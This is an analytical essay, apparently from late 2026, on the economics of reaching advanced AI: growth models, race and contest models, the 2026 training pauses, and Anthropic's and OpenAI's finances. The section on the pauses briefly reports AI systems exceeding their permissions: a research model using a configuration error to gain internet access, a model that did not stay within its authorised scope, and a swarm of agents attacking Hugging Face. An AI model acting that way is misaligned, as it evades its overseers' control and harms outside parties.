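The investor in *GATE* is a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who divides output between consumption and investment to make a typical household as well off as possible over time. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. This is reasonable for studying growth, but it leaves out private incentives because the planner counts the whole social return. One optional setting makes the planner ignore part of the benefits of research, and another adds uncertainty about how much automation a given amount of compute will make possible. Both tend to lower investment, but the user has to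 supply the size of the gap between social and private returns.

The best investment rate in a growth model depends mostly on how much growth one assumes AI will bring, so the rate isn't useful to someone who doesn't know which assumption is right. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. If AI resembles earlier information technology, the best investment rate in 2100 is 3.3% to 3.7% of output. If it resembles an industrial revolution, the best rate is 5.1% to 12.7%. The higher figure applies when governments hold warming below 2°C, which protects the future return on AI. At 2025's world output, 3.3% would be $3.9 trillion a year and 12.7% would be $15 trillion.

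### The distance from partial to full automation

Tom Davidson, in work for the funder Open Philanthropy, compared AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, with AI that could do all of them as well as a professional. His best guess was that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first.

If a training run for the 20% system cost $1 billion and nothing became more efficient, the run for the full system would cost $10 trillion. Davidson expected better chips, better algorithms and more spending to raise the effective compute in the largest runs at least fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take just under six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. He gave even odds that it would take less than three years, and about 80% that it would take less than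 ten.

Revenue from partial automation might also fund the move to full automation. Davidson thought AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, the world was spending roughly $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. Even if developers kept only 2.2% of the gains, Nordhaus's estimate of the share innovators capture, they would receive $220 billion a year, more than both research budgets together. But that would not cover a $10 trillion training run, so the argument depends on efficiency gains making training much cheaper.

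Davidson's 10,000 is a judgement, and he gave reasons why it could be far too high or too low. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees' brains, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't do even 20% of the tasks, which suggests that the gap between doing 20% of them and doing all of them is small. But machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, and the methods those machines used were far from able to do the rest. Tractors and threshing machines paid for themselves without leading to a machine that could do everything a farmer can. AI could likewise do a fifth of today's tasks by using its memory and speed, and then need very different methods for the rest.

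Fast progress could also reduce what the intermediate systems earn. A firm usually has to reorganise its work before it gets much out of partial automation, and Davidson notes that this typically takes decades. If managers expect that a system able to do the whole job will arrive within three years, many won't reorganise their departments around one that does a fifth of it.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two extremes. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, autonomous AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and firms can make as many agents as their compute allows. Across 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 2.0% a year with assistive AI and 5.8% with autonomous AI, against 1.8% with no AI. By 2045 the autonomous economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the assistive one.

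A few explosive runs raise that average considerably. The median growth rate with autonomous AI was 4.6%. After 20 years, an economy growing at that rate would be about 1.7 times as large as one growing at 2.0%, rather than 3.6 times. The direction of the result was also nearly certain from the start. Sytsma acknowledges that the assistive economy grows slowly because the model ties it to the human population, a limit that the autonomous economy doesn't have. The number of agents that a unit of compute can run had the most influence on the difference, and he classifies the range he used for it as highly speculative.

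In these simulations, AI agents improved growth only marginally where they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but where they made up over 90%, the advantage reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. However, the runs with the most AI researchers also drew favourable values for compute and agents' productivity, so the share of AI researchers does not explain the whole advantage. The simulations also value early systems only by their effect on the growth of the whole economy, but a coding assistant can earn its developer billions without visibly raising national growth.

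### What happens when machines can do everything

The formula from the worked example doesn't apply at full automation, because 1/(1−f)² grows without limit as f approaches 1. Something other than human work must then limit output. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that limit is compute. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of useful work, using a finite amount of compute for each.

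Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food and doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which his July 2025 draft called accessory work, can stay fixed while everything else grows. He gives hospitality and the arts as possible examples. He proves that if compute keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If one bottleneck were left entirely to people, the economy would produce ever more of everything else but a fixed amount of something essential, so moving some compute to that bottleneck would raise output. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because enough of them already do it cheaply.

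From then on, output grows at the same rate as compute, or faster if AI also does research. An hour of human work is worth at most the compute it would take to replace it. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up no lower than before AGI. But wages shrink towards zero as a share of income, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Developers earn nothing from knowing how to build AGI, because in Restrepo's competitive economy everyone has that knowledge. A developer would profit only by owning compute or by knowing something that others don't yet know.

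Whether the route there is smooth depends on whether compute or algorithms are the bottleneck. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the work that needs the least compute and move on as they build more data centres, so each new data centre adds some work that people will pay for. If algorithms are the bottleneck, machines take over tasks suddenly, whenever a method succeeds. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can do about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which makes the computers equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, but even a hundredfold increase since then would bring the total to ten million brains at most, compared with 3.6 billion workers. On these rough numbers, compute would be scarce for a while even if somebody discovered the right algorithm tomorrow. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic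 Advisory Council since May 2025, which he discloses.

### The bottleneck objection

Many economists expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to limit the gains from automating the others for a long time. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that only writes essays and constructs buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size. The task model gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights if the writers keep writing. If most of them become builders, output rises to about 3.3 times its original level.

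The essay applies the same reasoning to research. A scientist whose AI summarises every paper instantly still has to do lab work, such as pipetting, before writing the next one. The essay was published before GPT-5, and its doubts about whether developers could keep scaling up their models now look mistaken, but the argument about bottlenecks doesn't rely on them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

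In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. That date is better read as the point where the model stops working than as a forecast. The model uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Most of those studies give values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit for substitution between individual tasks.

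Critics mostly dispute the speed. In a reply titled *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because they think automation will come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. An elasticity estimated from past data can't be used to determine when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks.

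The objection is weaker for incentives than for growth. In the earlier example, machines do nine tasks for free and 100 workers do the tenth. Output is 100 times its old level and the workers receive all of it, so each earns 100 times as much. A machine that could do the tenth task would compete with those wages. The task that holds back growth is therefore also the most lucrative to automate, and developers have more reason to work on it as machines take over the other tasks.

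A large reward doesn't make the task any easier, though. Healthcare and education have grown steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods for decades, yet machines still don't do most of that work. Some bottlenecks aren't technical, so a better model wouldn't remove them. The Gradient mentions that London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace some or all of them has existed for decades.

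### The path that the models assume

None of these models can show that AI will move from partial to full automation through profitable steps, because each takes AI's progress in capability as given. Hanson assumes a steady fall in the price of computers. *GATE* uses a fixed rule for how many tasks a given amount of training compute will automate. Davidson chose the two ends of his gap and interpolated between them. Sytsma randomly drew a year from 2026 to 2030 as the earliest in which agents could start to multiply. Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives.

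In the worked example, if each of ten rounds of investment automates another tenth of the tasks, output rises by a larger amount each time. If the first three rounds automate 30% of the tasks, the next six automate none and the tenth automates the rest, output stays at about twice its original level for six rounds. Both paths use the same equation and end in full automation, and the equation doesn't show which is more likely.

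## Contest models: rivals, states and the pauses of 2026

The growth models leave out a developer's fear that somebody else will build human-level AI first. A firm without rivals invests only if it expects the machine to earn more than it costs. Once it has rivals, it must also consider what it would lose if one of them succeeded, and it may invest mainly to avoid that loss.

Economists study such situations as contests, in which several parties spend money to win a prize and the losers don't get their money back. In the simplest version, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $1 trillion. If one spends x and the other y, in billions of dollars, the expected profit of the one spending x is

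1,000 × x/(x + y) − x.

Suppose two firms compete for a $1 trillion prize, one spending x billion dollars and the other y billion. Another dollar of spending raises the first firm's expected prize by 1,000 × y/(x + y)² dollars, and the firm keeps spending until that gain falls to one dollar. Equal firms spend equal amounts, so the condition becomes 1,000/(4x) = 1 and each spends $250 billion. With n equal firms, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize.

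| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

Each additional firm raises total spending and lowers everyone's expected profit. With ten firms, 90% of the prize goes on the race itself.

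Now suppose the loser also loses its existing business, worth $400 billion. The difference between winning and losing is then $1.4 trillion, and each of two firms spends $350 billion. On average, each ends up $50 billion worse off than if nobody had raced, because its expected winnings of $500 billion are less than its expected loss of $200 billion plus the $350 billion it spends. But a firm that stays out loses the full $400 billion, so both race.

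A firm in this position will pay for a step that no customer wants if the step improves its chances of winning enough. Rivalry can therefore keep development going through a stage that earns no revenue, as long as the firms can fund it.

The simple contest model probably overstates spending. It assumes that one winner takes everything, but leads in AI have so far lasted only weeks or months, and a firm that comes second can still earn a lot. It also assumes that somebody always wins, so in the model a firm with no rivals could spend one dollar and collect the trillion.

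### What an intermediate prize does

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, built a contest in which everyone can fail. In their model, a team's chance of winning is

a × own spending / (b + own spending + rival's spending).

Here a is the highest chance of winning that the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard the research is. Even a team with no rival can fail, because b stays in the denominator. The teams try to maximise their chance of winning rather than their profit, and they spend as much as they can without expecting a loss.

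Suppose the prize is again $1 trillion, b is $100 billion, and a is 50% for team A and 40% for team B. Team A breaks even when it spends $400 billion, which gives it a 40% chance of winning. Once A has spent that much, B stays out because its first dollar would bring in only 80 cents on average. In general, only the most competitive team enters, unless several are exactly tied.

If A wants profit and B still only wants to win, A spends $80 billion and B spends $220 billion, even though A has the better technology. A's chance of winning is 10% and B's is 22%, so the chance that somebody builds AGI falls from 40% to 32%. A's expected profit is $20 billion, and B's is zero.

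Several developers were spending heavily in 2026, so the strict version of the model, with a single entrant, doesn't describe the industry. This could be because developers have mixed motives, because their teams are nearly equal in ability, or because more than one of them can share the prize. Naudé and Dimitri concluded more loosely that there would never be very many serious competitors. They noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Patents turned out to be a poor guide to who would compete, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on that list. Even now, though, few firms can afford to train a frontier model.

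The part of the model most relevant to the incremental path is a prize for an intermediate result, such as a very good AI system that falls short of AGI. Suppose this result is worth $200 billion and A has up to a 40% chance of reaching it but not AGI. A's break-even spending rises from $400 billion to $480 billion, and its chance of building AGI rises from 40% to just over 41%. The extra spending adds little to that chance because A was already going to spend a great deal.

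The effect of a useful intermediate product is much larger when AGI is unlikely. If A's highest possible chance of building AGI were 8% instead of 50%, no amount of spending would break even without the intermediate prize, and nobody would start. With the same prize as before, A could spend $60 billion and have a 3% chance of AGI and a 15% chance of the lesser result.

However, the intermediate prize in this model works only as insurance against failure. All the spending happens in one round, so income from the lesser result can't pay for the next attempt, whereas on an incremental path it could. The model therefore leaves out much of the financial benefit of small steps. It also assumes that the same research leads to both results. If a developer learned nothing about AGI from building a profitable office assistant, the assistant's revenue wouldn't raise A's chance.

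Naudé and Dimitri wanted governments to tax dangerous AGI, which would reduce the prize for building it. In the first example, A would give up the race at a tax rate of 80%. They also wanted governments to create intermediate prizes by buying advanced but safer systems. These purchases would raise investment in AGI too, which they say makes public control more urgent.

### Rivalry and precautions

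Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined a different danger of rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, as Naudé and Dimitri summarise it, each team has a random level of capability and chooses only its level of precautions, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its precautions determine how likely a disaster is.

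If the leading team is 0.3 ahead and its rival takes no precautions, the leader can be sure of winning only if it keeps its own precautions below 0.3. More teams usually means a smaller lead. When capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best of two teams is ahead by a third on average, while the best of five is ahead of the next by only a sixth. If capability matters more, so that it ranges from 0 to 3, these leads triple and the leader can take more precautions and still be sure of winning. This is the intuition behind two of the paper's results, that risk rises with the number of teams and falls as capability matters more. Risk also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

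The model assumes that every precaution makes a team less likely to win. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with his idea of a "race to the top". He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If a precaution attracts enough good researchers, it raises a team's score. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. This effect works best for precautions that recruits can see and that don't delay products for long.

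### When a state would pay

A government can join a race for reasons unrelated to profit. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper by Levin and Maas, asked when a massively funded project could bring AGI much closer. It used the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon programme as benchmarks for scale. Each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, which the paper converted to around $80 billion a year. Scientific projects with less strategic value cost far less. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, cost about $475 million a year to build.

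Whether such money helps depends on what Levin and Maas call a problem's surface area, or how easily many people can work on its parts at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to solve. By 1942 physicists could divide the work into parts such as enriching uranium and designing explosives. Levin and Maas call the corresponding stage of AI research a runway. A government can misjudge when that stage has arrived, as the American military research agency DARPA did when it spent about $100 million a year on an early attempt from 1983 to 1993, long before the field was ready. There may be no runway at all if one cheap idea suddenly turns existing systems into AGI.

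This distinction limits how far a government can replace missing revenue. Taxes can pay for the next system, even if it earns nothing, when building it takes only more chips and engineers, but $80 billion a year may achieve little if progress has stopped because a basic idea is missing.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway probably still lay ahead, partly because no AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year, although technology companies could have provided much more. They also expected a project on the scale of Apollo to be beyond private companies. That has since changed, with Anthropic alone raising about $79.4 billion from its stock market listing in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times. This suggests that investors now see a route to AGI worth funding, though they may be funding products short of AGI.

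Levin and Maas also argued that a state's incentives could change suddenly. While AGI seems distant, states give up little by cooperating and gain little by cheating. Once officials believe that enough money would produce AGI within a few years, they may fear that another state will build it first. In the simple contest, two states that expected to gain nothing by winning but to lose $4 trillion if the other won would each spend $1 trillion.

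*Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, describes this fear among military and intelligence leaders, alongside the public aims of economic and scientific leadership, but it is an advocate's account of private discussions. On the public record, China was already supporting AI directly in 2018 and aimed to lead the world in it by 2030, according to Naudé and Dimitri. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, says countries have "a growing stake" in developing the most capable systems. Anthropic's Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But both companies benefit when governments see American AI as vital, so their statements are weak evidence of what governments want.

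### The pauses of 2026

If rivalry is as strong as these models assume, a developer that pauses alone should lose money, and how much depends on how long it pauses. In the contest between two firms spending $250 billion each, a firm that cuts its spending by 10% lowers its expected prize by about $26 billion and saves $25 billion, for a net loss of about $1 billion. If it cuts spending by half, it loses about $42 billion. A pause is more expensive than a spending cut because the developer still has to pay for its data centres and staff. If it saved nothing, the losses would be about $26 billion and $167 billion. The simple contest model therefore makes short pauses affordable but long ones unattractive.

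The pauses so far have been short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened its security, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

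Other decisions that year were similar. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) for several weeks.

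These decisions followed incidents or worrying tests, and the contest models do not account for either. An AI model that breaks into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so a developer may pause out of self-interest.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next AI model fits the contest models less easily. By late October the company had decided to postpone pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, and Amodei described the decision in his November essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The contest models don't predict that a company in a close race would voluntarily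 give up that much time.

But the delay may matter less than it seems. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Amodei's six weeks and Lifland's two to three days can both be right, because a company can release its next model weeks late without much changing when the most powerful systems arrive.

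The delay also benefits Anthropic, which used the time partly to make the new model's parameters harder to steal. A thief could copy the model without paying for its training, so better security protects the company's return as well as the public. UA.News reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Moving staff is a more tangible sacrifice than the delay, though the information about both comes from the company itself.

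Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original start date or the new one. It accepts that the company did delay something, because Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed the delay among its risks, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and so a weak source. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The pauses evidently didn't end the race, and so far they are consistent with small deviations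 from it.

### Why developers ask for limits on everyone

The simple contest model predicts that rivals would welcome a limit that applied to all of them. If both firms halve their spending, their chances of winning stay the same and each saves $125 billion. Neither would cut its spending alone, so they need either a law or an agreement that lets each check that the other is complying.

Amodei asked for something close to this in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself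 only to the evaluators, the one step that didn't depend on anyone else.

In November Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait at every step would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the legal version by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary period is again much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone, as one would expect from a company with close rivals.

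Outside evaluators could make an agreement possible by showing each company what the others are doing. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the labs have not given evaluators full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI has promised to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, even though this information is commercially sensitive. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, so evidence about precautions would be more useful than evidence about capabilities.

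Critics see the same arithmetic as a reason for suspicion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect established companies from new ones. In the simple contest, reducing the number of firms from five to two raises each remaining firm's expected profit from $40 billion to $250 billion. An agreement among rivals to slow down could also violate competition law. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes slowing down. Nvidia sells the chips, so much of what developers saved by slowing down would come out of its revenue. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, because a limit can both reduce danger and raise established companies' profits.

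The American government has not agreed to slow down. President Donald Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. That position could reflect a fear of losing to China or simply a desire for more investment at home, so it hardly tests the contest model. The United States has arranged a hotline with China for AI incidents, which can help both countries without limiting what either spends.

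How much a country can slow down by itself depends on its lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, the United States would lose its whole lead by slowing down that much alone, unless export controls on chips lengthened the lead. Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. He would therefore pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. He would resume development only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

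## Company accounts: what frontier AI costs and earns

A developer can race at a loss only while somebody funds it, so its models' earnings matter a lot. Until late 2026, outsiders knew about these earnings mostly from leaks and the developers' announcements. On 26 October, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It added its third-quarter results a week later.

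### Anthropic's results

The figures below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its amendment, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The compute costs for 2024 and 2025 come from Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which puts the 2025 cost at about three times the 2024 cost.

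| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Net loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | – | −0.55 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | about 2.4 | −2.98 | 8.3 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | −8.06 | 42.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 16.29 | 8.95 | −0.69 | 80.7 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | −0.57 | 23.3 |

Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times the total for 2025. SEC rules require an audit of the full-year figures in a prospectus but not of the part-year figures, so the 2026 rows are somewhat less certain than the others. Anthropic also publishes "adjusted" results, its own measure, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations.

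The operating result is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, including research. Anthropic's net loss for those nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, because it included an accounting charge of $94.3 billion. Much of Anthropic's early funding came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the investor's claim is worth $9 billion, and the company must record a loss of $8 billion. It pays out no cash, though its other shareholders will own a smaller part of it after the swap.

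Amazon, which holds some of these notes, recorded the opposite. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic stake by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The operating result is therefore the better guide to what the business costs, although it also includes one-off items, such as a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors in 2025.

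### What the compute was for

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated how Anthropic divided its $8.95 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.4 billion, or 27%, and free access to Claude took at most $0.6 billion. The remaining $5.9 billion or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, serving customers had taken up to 44% of a much smaller total.

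Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents in the first half of 2025. In June, PitchBook (2026) had listed this margin among five unknowns that a buyer would need to know to justify Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had. A shortage lets a seller keep prices high, so the margin may not last once supply catches up.

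Out of $16.3 billion in revenue, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and fees to partners. The remaining $10.7 billion was more than enough to pay for the compute used in training and research, but salaries and other costs led to the operating loss of $0.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that the company's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash over the six months, the first time they had brought in more cash than they used. The cash result was better than the operating result partly because pay in shares uses no cash.

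So the products were close to paying for the whole research effort, but this compares different models. This year's revenue comes from models that a developer trained earlier, while this year's research is for models it will sell later. Suppose each model earns twice what it cost, and each costs four times as much as the one before. The first costs $1 billion and earns $2 billion while the developer spends $4 billion on the second, for a loss of $2 billion. The second then earns $8 billion while the developer spends $16 billion on the third, for a loss of $8 billion. The losses grow even though each model earns twice its cost. If nobody buys the third model, the $5 billion that the first two earned above their costs covers less than a third of the third's cost.

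Anthropic's accounts up to 2025 look like the early part of that example. Its operating losses for 2023 to 2025 totaled $11.6 billion, and in the next six months it had almost that much left after the costs of serving and selling. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for a single model, because Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool. The $5.9 billion covers experiments as well as an unknown number of training runs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as depending on AI improving AI, so some of the models' internal use is itself research.

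### A profit, then a loss

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and then lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the reversal mainly to $5 billion of compute secured through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

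Anthropic pointed out that its revenue had grown 1,127% over the year, while compute costs had grown 382%. But between the second and third quarters, compute costs grew faster than revenue, by 78% against 47%. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies a compute bill of about $5.6 billion. In the third quarter, revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.71. The latest growth cost more than the growth before it, although a company that rents expensive chips because it is turning customers away is in a better position than one that can't find customers.

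Anthropic needs much more growth to meet its spending commitments. They total $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year. Some payments run to 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

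The first of those numbers is the most useful because it can be compared with current sales. If Anthropic spends $69.8 billion on compute over the year and earns revenue at the third quarter's rate of $1.71 per dollar of compute, its revenue will be about $120 billion, 76% above the latest pace. If revenue instead stayed at that pace, it would be less than the compute bill alone.

Anthropic can cancel its largest deal for Nvidia chips on 90 days' notice after early 2027. That deal, with SpaceX's AI division, is worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. But Anthropic owes at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can't cancel $161.2 billion of chip leases with Broadcom. These suppliers deliver over many years, so Anthropic has to guess in 2026 how much demand it will have in 2030.

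Amodei described this danger in a podcast early in 2026. He said that if a company buys enough compute for tenfold annual growth but grows only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter growth, repeated for a year, would be about 4.6-fold. That doesn't mean it is going bankrupt, because it evidently had too little compute, but it has since committed to far more.

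### OpenAI and the owners of the chips

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported on leaked, audited financial statements that the Financial Times independently verified. The table uses the breakdown of those statements in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs).

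| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue (mostly serving users) | 2.65 | 7.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In 2025 OpenAI's revenue almost exactly covered the cost of serving users and of sales and marketing. That left nothing for research, so outside money had to pay for all of the next model. OpenAI's results differ from Anthropic's partly because only about 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay. The figures also cover different periods. Anthropic was losing a lot of money in 2025 too, and its margins improved in 2026, a year for which OpenAI's accounts aren't public.

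OpenAI's operating loss was $20.92 billion, excluding charges for its conversion into a for-profit company. Jacobs writes that the underlying loss was closer to $8 billion without those charges, but that can't be right as a measure of the business, because the operating loss excludes them too. Most reports put the net loss at $38.5 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts it at $60.4 billion. The operating loss is the same in both.

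The leaked accounts also show how much an announced figure can differ from booked revenue. Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г* (2026) cites OpenAI's finance chief for annual revenue of over $20 billion in 2025, about 50% more than the $13.07 billion in the accounts. The larger number makes sense as a run rate, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, because monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by December.

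The only figures available for OpenAI in 2026 are unaudited run rates. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. By late November it was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The Journal attributed the shortfall to a lukewarm reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. If that is correct, GPT-6.2 was an expensive step that brought in little new revenue, though two months is too short a time to tell whether it failed or only started slowly.

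SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, earns money by selling compute to a competitor, Anthropic. Your AI Reference (2026), a minor website that relays CNBC's reading of SpaceX's June prospectus, puts Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month. Under the contract in Anthropic's prospectus, they will rise to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, at full delivery. This income gives SpaceX a return on its chips even if xAI's models don't pay for themselves.

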